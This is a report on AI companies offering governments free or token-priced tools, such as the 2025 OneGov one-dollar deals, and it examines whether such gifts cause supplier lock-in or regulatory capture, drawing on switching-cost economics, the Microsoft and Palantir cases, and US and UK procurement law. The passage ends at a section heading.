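# Free and near-free AI tools for governments, and their effect on how the donor is regulated

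## What AI firms give governments, and how a gift could affect regulation

AI companies give governments software, computing power, expert help and early access to new models, often for free or for a token price. The practice drew attention in August 2025, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each offered their products to US federal agencies for one dollar. Critics fear that such gifts will lead governments to regulate these companies less strictly. The companies and agencies describe the arrangements as a cheap way to improve public services and, in some cases, to protect vital computer systems from attack.

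An in-kind donation is a gift of goods, services or access instead of money. A sale at a price far below cost is similar, since the buyer receives almost all of the value as a gift. AI firms mostly give capability, meaning the power to use a model, run large computations, call on expert staff, or examine a system that the public cannot yet use. Unlike a donor of cash, a donor of capability usually keeps some control over the gift, because the model runs on computers that the donor or its partners operate, and the donor sets the price when the free period ends. The main exception is models that a government can download and run on its own machines.

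Regulatory influence is any effect an outside party has on the content of rules, their enforcement, or the design of the bodies that enforce them. Much of it is harmless, and regulators need some of it because companies know things about their products that nobody else does. Regulatory capture is the harmful case, in which an industry's influence causes regulation to persistently serve that industry at the public's expense.

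Scholars define regulatory capture differently. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), includes any process by which special interests affect state intervention, so a company that talks a ministry out of a foolish rule would count as having captured it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test, under which industry influence must have produced an outcome that goes against the public interest. This test is more useful for judging gifts, because a close relationship between a company and an agency isn't enough to show capture. It also covers capture that makes regulation stricter. In the classic theory, established firms want strict rules because they keep new competitors out, so a donor with friends in government might ask for tougher regulation of other companies.

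### Five forms of gift

The offer at a nominal price has attracted the most attention. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, makes government-wide deals directly with technology firms through its OneGov programme. On 6 August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that any participating federal agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for a year for $1. According to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, the earlier contract price was $191 per user per year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

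Cloud credits are allowances that a customer can spend only on one provider's computing services. On 7 August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that Amazon Web Services would offer federal civilian agencies up to $1 billion in credits, available until the end of 2028. Some of the credits help agencies modernise their systems, and the deal gives agencies access to Amazon specialists who can help them move to the cloud.

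AI firms can provide free staff and training through a third party. In July 2025 Meta announced $1 million for a fellowship that places AI experts in British government departments for a year (Meta, 2025). The money goes to the Alan Turing Institute, a research body that runs the scheme. At least one fellow is a university academic, according to King's College London's *King's robotics and AI specialist helps government upgrade public services*. This arrangement ties the government to Meta less closely than a loan of Meta's own employees would. Still, the UK government gave Meta's Llama as its example of the tools fellows would use.

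Pre-release access lets a government body test a model before the public can use it. On 5 May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, signed agreements for such tests with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Under the agreements, developers may hand over versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

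The fifth form is access to a security model that the developer has kept from general release. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic extended access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia’s cyber defenders* reported that Australia's national security agencies were among the recipients.

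The word "gift" doesn't quite fit these last two forms. A developer presumably learns something when CAISI examines its model, so both sides benefit. Price is also a poor measure of what the recipient gets. ExecutiveGov reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview, but an agency outside the programme could not have bought access. Anthropic chose who got the model, and in April 2026 it left out the main US cyber-defence agency while other agencies were already using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

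### Who receives the gift

A parks service that drafts letters with ChatGPT has no power over OpenAI. For an agency that only uses the tool, the questions are practical: whether it works, whether the data are safe, and what it would cost to stop using it.

A purchasing body such as GSA decides which suppliers the rest of government can easily buy from, and on what terms. The worry here is fairness to competitors. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* argues that a one-dollar price entrenches the supplier inside government and undercuts smaller AI companies that could never afford to match it.

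Regulators and testers have the job of judging the firms that give to them. They also have the best reason of any recipient to accept, because nobody can examine an unreleased model unless the developer supplies it. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel writes that good oversight may require people close to the development of the technology, but that a regulator that learns everything from the companies risks "informational capture". Staff on loan from industry build expertise but also raise the suspicion that they will go back to industry.

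GSA (2025) announced a one-dollar deal for Claude on 12 August 2025 that was also open to Members of Congress and the judiciary, pending their approval. Legislators write the rules. They deal with interested parties every day and aren't expected to be neutral, so the concern is how they come to understand the technology and whether voters can see the relationship. Judges, by contrast, hear lawsuits against AI companies and owe both sides impartiality.

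The same government department can both set AI policy and work with AI firms. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI policy and contains the institute that tests frontier models. It also has a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on public services. Privacy International notes that the department's representatives describe such partnerships as "collaborations" rather than procurement.

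### From gift to decision

For a gift to change regulation, officials must first use the tool the firm gives them. That use must then produce dependence or goodwill, which must in turn change a later decision about the firm.

A gift can make a government dependent on the supplier. Once staff have built their daily work around a product, switching to another takes money and time and disrupts their work (economists call these switching costs), which gives the government a reason to avoid a quarrel with the supplier. A gift can also create goodwill, because people tend to favour someone who has given them something, even when nobody has asked for a favour in return. Either effect can occur without the firm intending it or officials noticing it.

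Any of the links can fail. Staff may ignore the tool. An agency may use several rival products and be able to drop any of them, which is roughly what GSA's own testing platform allows by offering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta side by side. Most importantly, the person who makes the regulatory decision may never have used the donated tool. A parks official's liking for ChatGPT doesn't affect a consumer-protection case against OpenAI unless it influences the people handling the case, perhaps through a White House that values the savings or a general feeling across government that the company is a partner. In the one-dollar deals, this link between users and decision-makers looks like the weakest. It is much stronger for a testing body, where the same people may receive the access and judge the firm, and where dependence begins on the first day.

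### What would count as evidence

Evidence that a gift influenced regulation has to show that a decision would have been different without it, which timing alone cannot do. In the month before the one-dollar deals, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that favoured rapid adoption and lighter regulation. GSA presented the ChatGPT offer as a way of carrying out that plan, as did OpenAI in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). Firms have reason to give to a government that already wants light rules, and such a government would probably write light rules anyway, so gifts and lenient regulation would occur together even if the gifts had no effect.

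More persuasive evidence would come from comparing similar public bodies of which only some received the gift, from internal records that show officials weighing their relationship with the donor, or from an enforcement decision that changed after the agency came to rely on the donor. The early critics had none of this. Edwards (2025) argues in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that the one-dollar deals increase industry capture and leave the government reliant on two companies, but identifies no regulatory decision that changed. Privacy International sees governments turning from regulators into customers and business partners. That may well be right, but the change in attitude could have come first and led to the purchases. Both were writing within weeks of the deals, which left little time for any decision to change.

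There are also innocent explanations for the gifts, the most obvious being that firms want customers. A software company would make such offers for that reason even if no regulator existed. GSA says it launched the deals because agencies wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition. Under a new agreement, due to start on 1 October 2026, GSA offers agencies ChatGPT at half price for 27 months, which looks like what follows an ordinary free trial.

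Public benefit is another explanation for these gifts, and evidence supports it for the security models. Anthropic reports that roughly 50 initial partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity software flaws. For the British fellowship, Meta argues that open models free the government from dependence on closed systems from overseas companies. Meta has an interest in this argument because it publishes an open model, but the argument may still be right.

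Finally, governments themselves ask for discounts. In announcing the ChatGPT deal, GSA publicly encouraged other American AI companies to follow OpenAI's lead. When a customer that large invites discounts, they may be better evidence of the government's power over the firms than of the firms' power over the government.

These innocent explanations all concern motive, which affects the outcome less than either side tends to assume. An agency can become unable to give up a tool that a firm offered in good faith, and a gift meant to win favor can fail completely. Still, the explanations show that a gift alone doesn't prove that the donor wanted, or got, softer treatment.

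### How two studies classify influence

Researchers who catalogue corporate influence over AI policy have mostly focused on influence other than free tools for governments. The largest recent catalogue, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying to the "hyping" of technologies. The researchers then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and recorded 249 instances.

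Researchers had shared 25 of those articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 came from Reuters, which the team chose for its reliability, and were published during three periods around international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act between October 2023 and March 2025. The team filtered the Reuters articles by keywords in their titles, checked them for relevance and then drew a sample. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. Because that gap is so wide, the overall totals depend at least as much on where the team looked as on what companies do.

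Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles, overlapped on at least one in another 44, and had none in common in 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, dropping any that either coder thought had too little evidence. Low initial agreement is understandable with so many categories, but it suggests that "capture" is hard to recognise in a news story, even for people who have spent months defining it. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to quantify how much capture occurs and that their results do not show its effects on regulatory outcomes. They nevertheless conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than the counts can support.

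None of the 27 categories specifically covers gifts of product. The nearest are political contributions, funding of research and education, and bribery. One short description mentions contributions to "an authority", which a reader could stretch to cover free software for an agency, but the fuller definition refers to a political entity or person. During the coding, one coder labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and the defence start-up Helsing as economic coercion. The press had reported the partnership as an attempt by Mistral to build closer ties with the German government. The team then narrowed that category to explicit threats and removed the label. The count therefore excludes winning favour by being useful, although Birhane and colleagues observe elsewhere that governments depend deeply on the infrastructure of large technology companies.

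Wei and colleagues list donations and gifts among the ways industry can influence AI policy, but they mean contributions to elected officials' campaigns and personal gifts to officials or their staff, such as a free holiday. Their definition does not cover a chatbot licence for a whole department. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them in the United States and none then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models, and showed them a table of possible channels of influence. Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and donations and gifts in four. Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many were uneasy about the level of industry influence. The interviews took place about 18 months before the first one-dollar deal.

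Wei and colleagues discuss the closest match to an in-kind donation under the "revolving door" between industry and government. One expert told them that some government roles have no funding or depend on third parties for it, and that companies can fill the gap. A former congressional staffer added that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Whether that is industry influence or better-informed lawmaking depends on the merits of the rule that did not pass, which the interviews cannot settle. The first remedy Wei and colleagues propose for regulatory capture is to build technical capacity inside government, with public AI infrastructure and funding independent of industry, whereas free tools and visiting experts provide capacity that depends on industry.

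## From a free offer to dependence on one supplier

A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost so much that the customer stays, even though a rival now offers something better or cheaper. Government agencies become locked in without deciding to, over a year or two, through steps that each look sensible at the time.

Before an agency can use the tool, its security staff must check it, connect it to the agency's accounts and files, and decide which data employees may put into it. A rival product would need the same checks, so the first tool to pass them has an advantage. Employees then learn to use the tool, and some of what they learn, such as where its model tends to go wrong, doesn't help them use another. After some months, teams store their project files and standard instructions in the tool, build small automated assistants on top of it, and stop doing the task the old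 way. Alternatives begin to disappear, because a manager who notices that the agency pays for two products with the same function will usually cancel one, and the people who knew the old system move to other jobs. When the free period ends, the agency must either pay for the tool or undo a year's work.

How dependent an agency becomes on one supplier varies by product. Staff who only use a chatbot in a browser to draft letters can switch to another in an afternoon, but replacing a security system on every laptop in a ministry takes much longer. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, places AI assistants somewhere in between. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports her view that the cheap federal deals may not tie agencies to one product technically, but that habit already ties them to it. She told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy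 her own Claude account and the projects in it.

FedScoop also cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved. Staff who lose a popular official tool may turn to unofficial ones, which would make an agency reluctant to withdraw it. But the figure also suggests that many employees change tools quite readily, which is evidence against lock-in.

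### What a supplier can charge after the free year

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys the economics of switching costs. The simplest model it discusses has two identical firms, one customer and two periods. Supplying the product costs either firm c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. Switching firms in the second period costs the customer s. Neither firm can commit in advance to its second-period price, and the customer wants the product enough to buy it in both periods.

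In the second period, the rival cannot charge less than c₂ without making a loss. Moving to the rival would therefore cost the customer at least c₂ + s, so the existing supplier can charge just under that amount, keep the sale and make a profit of about s. Both firms expect this profit, so they compete for it in the first period and push the first price down to c₁ − s, which is below cost. Over the two periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as if switching were free.

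A cheap first year followed by an expensive second one doesn't have to harm the customer. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing and see nothing predatory in it in this simple case. But they warn that the simple case is misleading, because competition in the first period often fails to return all of the later profit to customers. The low early price also encourages people to use too much of the product, and the high later price makes them use too little. Rivals find it hard to enter on a large scale when most customers would have to pay to switch. On balance, Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

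In a government agency, unlike in the model, the person who benefits from the bargain is often not the one who pays the later bill. An official who accepts a free year can report a saving immediately, while the higher renewal price comes out of a successor's budget. This makes it easier to accept an offer that is bad value over its whole life.

Suppose a supplier gives a hypothetical agency of 10,000 users a free year, at a cost to the supplier of $60 per user, or $600,000 in total. If moving to another product would cost the agency $150 per user in retraining, security checks and lost time, the supplier can later charge up to $1.5 million more than its rival before the agency would save money by leaving. That would cover the cost of the gift and leave the supplier with $900,000. If switching costs only $40 per user, the premium cannot exceed $400,000, so lock-in alone would not cover the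 cost of the gift.

The $1.5 million is a total that the supplier cannot collect every year, because an agency that expected to pay that premium annually would switch. Over a three-year contract, the supplier could add at most $500,000 a year, or $50 per user. Strong competition at the start would also reduce the $900,000, since rivals would offer longer free periods or free training to win the agency.

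The supplier's return depends heavily on how many people come to rely on the tool. If only 3,000 of the 10,000 users do, and switching would cost $150 for each of them, the supplier can charge a premium of up to $450,000, so a gift that cost $600,000 loses money. A supplier therefore has good reason to pay for installation and training as well as for the software.

A supplier can also profit from a free trial without lock-in, by selling a good product at a normal margin to customers who tried it and liked it. Charging after the free year is therefore poor evidence of dependence. Better evidence would be a price well above what a customer who was free to switch would pay for an equally good product.

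Older evidence suggests that public agencies tend to stay with a supplier. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study by Greenstein of federal mainframe purchases in the 1970s. Greenstein found that agencies were likely to buy again from their existing vendor, even after he accounted for other reasons the vendor and agency might have suited each other.

### Microsoft's White House Offer

Microsoft's dealings with the US government after 2021 closely follow the steps to lock-in. ProPublica reported the story with help from eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer, most of whom spoke anonymously.

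It began with the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, in which Russian state hackers stole data from federal agencies, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. Many federal employees had a Microsoft licence called the G3, which lacked security features that might have alerted their agencies to the intrusion. Those features came with the G5, whose retail price was nearly 60% higher. Microsoft had tried for years to sell agencies the upgrade, with little success, because they balked at the price and already had other vendors for some of the same functions.

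White House officials wanted Microsoft to include the advanced security features in the licences the government already had. An executive told ProPublica that giving them away permanently was a nonstarter inside the company. Microsoft instead offered the features free for a limited time. At a White House summit on cyber security in August 2021, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services to help upgrade the government's defences. The time limit on the free features made lock-in possible. Had Microsoft agreed to the officials' original request, agencies would have got the same protection without a higher bill a year later.

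Microsoft provided the upgrades free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them. Under one proposal that ProPublica reviewed, the consultants would work inside agencies, with government desks and phones and access to federal networks. They would also train employees to use the products. Former salespeople said the aim was to make the upgrades "sticky", or hard to give up.

Microsoft had already learned that making a product free was not enough to get agencies to use it. Earlier in 2021, it had offered them a free year of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks, and fewer accepted than it wanted. Both offers followed SolarWinds, but the second came with people to install the products. The products were different, so this is far from a controlled comparison. Still, it supports what Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesman, told ProPublica, which is that agencies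 don't use software just because it is free, since installing it and retraining staff is a nuisance.

According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for the G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies also upgraded. Microsoft's salespeople advised departments to save money by dropping other companies' security products, which the G5 had made redundant. Microsoft employees called this the "take-out" strategy. Executives at two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, said their companies lost federal business after the deals. The salespeople also expected the upgrades to increase agencies' use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where charges rise with storage and computing use.

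Microsoft says its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration while foreign governments were attacking federal agencies. Steve Faehl, who leads security for its federal business, said that agencies were free to use other vendors, that there was no guarantee they would buy the licences, and that agencies kept the upgrades because the products worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors. John Sherman, then its chief information officer, denied any favouritism and said the department went ahead because it knew the product worked.

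This defence may be right. Every customer might convert because they are trapped, or because the product is good and they have just had a bad scare. Telling which would require knowing what other vendors would have charged for comparable protection, and the department declined to say which vendors it had evaluated. Sondhi, the most quotable of the named critics, now works for Trellix, one of the companies that lost business.

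The evidence of what Microsoft intended is stronger. Three people who worked in sales said a vice president had asked for forecasts of which customers would pay for the G5 once the offer ended. A former sales leader recalled that "it was explicit that this was the end game". Microsoft replied that companies in nearly every industry make forecasts. That is true, but a forecast of this kind implies that the company saw the free year as a step towards a sale. Contracting lawyers told ProPublica that the arrangement may have broken procurement law, which Microsoft denies. In June 2024 the company also offered rural hospitals a free year of the private-sector equivalent of the G5.

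### OneGov and the 2026 renewals

ProPublica has since compared the White House Offer with OneGov and advised agencies to be wary of free offers. The OneGov offers also combined a token price and a time limit with help getting started. For ChatGPT, OpenAI brought in the consultancies Slalom and Boston Consulting Group to support deployment and training.

The big difference is that several rivals made similar offers within weeks of one another. After OpenAI and Anthropic had each set a price of $1, GSA announced that Google would charge $0.47 per agency for a package built around its Gemini models. xAI then offered its Grok models for $0.42. GSA described this as the lowest price and longest term so far, and xAI added dedicated engineers and a path to upgraded enterprise subscriptions. This looks much like the first period of Farrell and Klemperer's model, in which firms compete for customers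 who will be worth more later.

| Product | Price per agency in 2025 | Terms by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 | No licence fee and 50% off usage, until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 40% off usage |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 | Same price, extended to 28 February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 | Original offer, valid until March 2027 |

In September 2026 GSA put OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion. About $1.4 billion of that came from AI agreements, which had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee. GSA's figure probably measures the discount from normal prices. If so, it overstates what taxpayers saved, because few agencies would have bought full-price licences for everyone.

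Having access to a tool is also different from relying on it. In May a GSA official counted just over 120 orders for the AI offers. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had more than a million users across federal, state and local government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), about 500 US government organisations at all levels use Claude, and usage in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. Usage would grow quickly if agencies were becoming dependent, but if it started very low, it may still be low after a 20-fold rise.

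Tillipman predicted in a March 2026 paper that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". The first terms offered when the deals began to expire were milder than this suggested. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the half-price ChatGPT deal that began in October also waived the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and required no minimum commitment. Anthropic extended its original deal by a month, then moved to a similar one with a smaller discount and no minimum. Google's reseller had told agencies that they must renew at a per-user price when the promotion ended, but Google extended the 47-cent offer in September. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported a second extension in November.

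Agencies that use ChatGPT and Claude now pay far more than a dollar, which fits both lock-in and an ordinary free trial. Comparing old customers with new ones is more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic both extended their new discounts to state and local governments, including those that had no part in the federal one-dollar deals. An agency that spent a year getting used to ChatGPT therefore pays the same rate as a city that has never tried it, so OpenAI isn't charging dependent customers more, though it may be exploiting their dependence in other ways.

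This evidence isn't quite conclusive. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a firm that has to charge everyone the same price will often set it above what it would offer to win new customers and below what it could charge captive ones. The companies also set the list prices from which the discounts are calculated. But OpenAI puts the US public-sector workforce at about 23 million people, and only a small part of it has ChatGPT so far, so the company has good reason to keep its price low for now. On the evidence so far, competition is holding prices down, and the bargain period has simply become longer. Google's pricing fits this reading, since a firm confident that its customers could not leave would have little reason to keep charging 47 cents.

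Google's offer also creates a natural test of lock-in. Since October, agencies have been able to choose between ChatGPT at half price and Gemini for almost nothing. Those that stay with ChatGPT must think it is better, find switching too much trouble, or use both. Figures on how many agencies switched in the months after October, and how much switching cost them, would be better evidence about lock-in than any of the announcements.

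Dependence may increase an agency's bill before the supplier raises its price. Under the new terms, agencies pay for what they use. If an agency's usage grows fourfold by 2028, it will pay twice as much at half price as it would pay today at full price. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites Gartner analysts who say customers find such costs hard to predict because vendors don't make clear how they count and bill usage. GSA also warns agencies that usage costs can grow quickly and advises them to set limits. Pricing by use does make it easier to leave a supplier than a per-user licence with a minimum order would, because an agency's bill falls as it gradually moves work elsewhere.

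GSA has a reasonable case for the arrangement. Before OneGov, agencies bought the same software separately through resellers. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, argued that this weakened the government's bargaining power and left agencies with different terms for the same product, and that buying as one customer gives the government more leverage. The free year also gave agencies information. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected suppliers to arrive at renewal with figures for actual usage and the cost of providing it. An agency that knows how much its staff use a tool can better judge its price. The supplier has those figures too, and can see which agencies use its product most heavily.

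OpenAI reports that Georgia's Department of Revenue cut the time needed to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. Anthropic reports that in a four-week pilot in Utah with 34 software developers, 71% said they had saved at least 20 hours by the end. The companies chose these examples, and developers' estimates of their own time savings are not very reliable. But if even half of the benefit is real, an agency could sensibly renew at a much higher price without being trapped. A useful product would still make the agency more dependent on the supplier, because the agency would have more to lose by falling out with it.

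### Cloud credits

Cloud computing credits can make a customer more dependent on a supplier than a chatbot licence can, because the customer uses them to build systems. An agency that moves its databases and applications onto one company's cloud will adapt them to that company's services. When the credits run out, the systems are still on that cloud, and the agency starts paying the normal charges.

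The modernisation credits in Amazon's OneGov agreement probably matter more for lock-in than its other credits. They help agencies move old systems off the government's own machines, which is slow and expensive work that no agency wants to repeat. The agreement is non-exclusive, as Washington Technology's *GSA, Amazon sign onto new centralized cloud pact* (2025) noted, and it followed similar ones with Google and Oracle. An agency can therefore choose among several clouds at the start, but that choice becomes less valuable once its systems are running on one of them.

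The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, examined how hard it is for customers to leave a cloud provider in an inquiry that ended in July 2025. According to the CMA's summary of the results, *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft each have up to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud services and hold significant market power. Customers have difficulty switching because providers charge egress fees to move data out, and because technical differences make it hard to run or move applications across clouds. The CMA also found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its key business software than it charges customers of its own cloud, which makes that software more expensive to run on other clouds.

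These findings concern cloud customers in general, most of whom paid from the start, but they identify what makes switching difficult and show that some of it is the supplier's choice. Retraining inevitably takes time, but a company can abolish an egress fee by changing its price list. Under pressure from the CMA, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop the fees for UK customers who are switching provider, for at least 180 days, and to reduce them for customers who use several clouds at once. The CMA says it is not yet clear how much this will widen customers' choice.

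Buyers can ask for the same thing. The OneGov deal with Oracle that GSA (2025) announced included a 75% discount on some of Oracle's technology and no egress fees. In the invented example, a concession like this moves the switching cost from $150 towards $40. It costs the supplier little if the supplier expects to keep the customer on merit, so a refusal would suggest that the supplier is relying on the switching cost instead.

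### Palantir and the NHS

The British health service is a recent example of how hard it can be to leave a supplier. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, reportedly began working for the NHS in 2020 under a £1 pandemic contract. In November 2023 NHS England chose a consortium led by Palantir to provide the Federated Data Platform, which connects data that hospitals and other NHS bodies hold in different places and formats. The contract was worth up to £330 million over seven years. According to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), NHS England committed to the first three years, from March 2024, with options to extend.

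That gave the government a chance to leave in early 2027. Campaigners, health workers and MPs wanted it to, because they objected to the views of Palantir's founders and to the risk of dependence on one supplier. Two parliamentary committees also called for the contract to end. Ministers extended it anyway, and on 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir would stay for two more years, until March 2029. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that the government will start looking for a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects the process to take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said that the NHS must avoid over-dependence. He did not say whether Palantir may bid again.

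Time seems to have been the main obstacle to replacing Palantir. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, written for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) quoted a Financial Times report that a government review had found it impractical to replace the company within four months. Hegarty objected that the contract obliges Palantir to provide support for up to 24 months if the NHS ends it, so nobody needed to find a replacement in four. If that is right, the NHS could have ended the contract, and ministers chose not to. They may have expected a departing supplier to do the work badly, or they may have been content with the platform. Palantir called the extension good news for patients.

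Either way, the switching cost kept Palantir in place for two more years, but the government has announced an end date and wants more room for British suppliers and open standards. Even if the £1 contract did come first, that doesn't show that its low price won Palantir the larger one, because the company would have gained experience and contacts from the early work at any price.

### Buyers and regulators

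The officials who became dependent in these cases were buyers and users. The cases provide much less evidence about the people who write and enforce rules, and that evidence is mixed.

Officials still criticised Microsoft after the White House Offer. Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of senior US officials in 2023, when parts of the Defense Department were already paying for the G5. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft and pressed the company to overhaul its security culture. In Britain, where much of the public sector runs on Microsoft software, the CMA announced that it would begin investigating that software in May 2026. Its own inquiry had recommended that it prioritise separate investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, but it chose to keep negotiating with the two firms instead of opening them. The CMA gives speed and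 the firms' concessions as its reasons. Nothing in its account suggests that the government's own reliance on these suppliers played a part, although a regulator would be unlikely to say so if it had. Anthropic was in a legal battle with the Pentagon in the same month that it renewed its discount for civilian agencies.

One American case comes closer to regulation. FedRAMP, a small programme within GSA, checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies. ProPublica found that FedRAMP authorised a major Microsoft cloud product despite serious reservations about the product's security, after the company wore down the programme's staff over five years. The decision favoured a supplier the government depended on heavily. But ProPublica attributes it partly to FedRAMP's lack of resources to carry on, and free software had no obvious role in that.

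Dependence on a supplier does directly weaken the government's power to ban a company from federal contracts, which the US can do when a company breaks procurement rules. James Nagle, a lawyer and former Army contracting official, told ProPublica that this was highly unlikely to happen to a vendor as large as Microsoft. A ban would force agencies to replace the company's products, and the government would pay the switching cost. In the invented example, an agency that expelled its supplier would lose up to $1.5 million. A fine or a new safety rule doesn't have this drawback, because the agency can keep using the product while the supplier pays or complies, unless the supplier responds by threatening to withdraw.

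## Procurement law and contract terms for free and below-cost offers

US law treats free help, free goods and one-dollar sales differently, and its rule on free help is the strictest. The Antideficiency Act, which stops officials from committing money that Congress has not provided, also forbids them to accept "voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress introduced the ban in the nineteenth century because agencies short of money had let people work unpaid, and those people later asked Congress for their wages.

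A company can still work for nothing if it agrees in writing beforehand to give up any later claim to payment. An agency would need such a gratuitous-services agreement, or a contract that covered the work, before it let a supplier's consultants install a free product, as Microsoft's did under the White House Offer. The agreement protects the agency from a bill for the installation, but it doesn't limit what the supplier can charge for the product when the free period ends.

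Free goods are gifts, and an agency may not keep a gift for its own use unless a statute allows it, because the gift gives the agency more resources than Congress chose to provide. Many agencies have such a statute. The Secretary of Commerce, for example, can accept gifts of property that help the department, including CAISI, do its work. Access to a chatbot on a company's own computers could count as property or as a service, so a careful agency would check the rules for both.

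Charging one dollar avoids most of these problems. The agency becomes a buyer, and a supplier that has agreed to a dollar has no claim to more. For much the same reason, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, has also accepted contracts under which the agency pays nothing. Under a contract, procurement law applies instead of gift law, and it deals mainly with price and fair competition.

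### Buying-in

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchases, doesn't forbid suppliers to sell at a loss, but it restricts what they can do afterwards. Under the FAR's *3.501-1 Definition*, a supplier is "buying-in" if it makes an offer below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later, for example by overcharging for changes to the contract or winning follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices".

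A free year is not buying-in if the supplier only hopes to sell at its normal price afterwards. Microsoft's sales forecasts for the G5 would not be enough to prove buying-in without evidence that Microsoft expected to inflate the later price to recover the cost of the free year.

The FAR makes the contracting officer, who can sign and change contracts for the agency, responsible for preventing this. The officer must make sure that the supplier doesn't recover its losses through change orders or through follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis", as SamSearch's *FAR 3.501-2* explains. Cost analysis means examining what the product costs the supplier to provide. Agencies rarely do this for commercial software, because they judge its price against the market. It would also be difficult for AI, since a supplier can divide the cost of training a model among its customers in many ways. The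 duty therefore has little effect on commercial software purchases, where AI firms make their cheapest offers.

The FAR's advice on prevention is more useful. FindLaw's *48.3.501-2 General* gives two methods: asking for a single price covering several years, or agreeing in advance on prices for the extra quantities the programme will need. Either method settles the later price while the agency can still choose another supplier. The public terms of the first OneGov deals did not settle later prices. Shortly before the deals expired, FedScoop found no renewal price on the reseller's page for Claude, and on its page for ChatGPT only a statement that later prices would depend on the number of users.

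A low price also means less checking. When the one-dollar deals began, an agency could place an order of up to $10,000 with any suitable supplier on GSA's pre-negotiated contracts without comparing offers. The threshold makes sense for office chairs, where a small order carries a small risk, but the price of a first order is a poor guide to the agency's commitment when staff will build their work around the software.

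### Free deals in Britain

British rules have a similar gap. Under the Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, departments should keep a register of the gifts they receive, with estimated values. The full duties of the Procurement Act 2023 apply only to contracts above a threshold, about £135,000 for central government in 2026. Officials estimate a contract's value from what the department could expect to pay, including any options to extend. A free pilot can therefore exceed the threshold if its contract includes a paid extension, but normally doesn't if the paid work comes under a separate contract. A memorandum of understanding that involves no payment, such as the British government's with Anthropic, normally falls outside the procurement rules altogether.

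The Act also lets a department reject an abnormally low bid, after giving the supplier a chance to show that it can do the work for that price. This protects the department against a supplier that might go bankrupt halfway through the contract. A large AI company could easily show that it can afford to supply a ministry for £1.

### The Ask Sage protests

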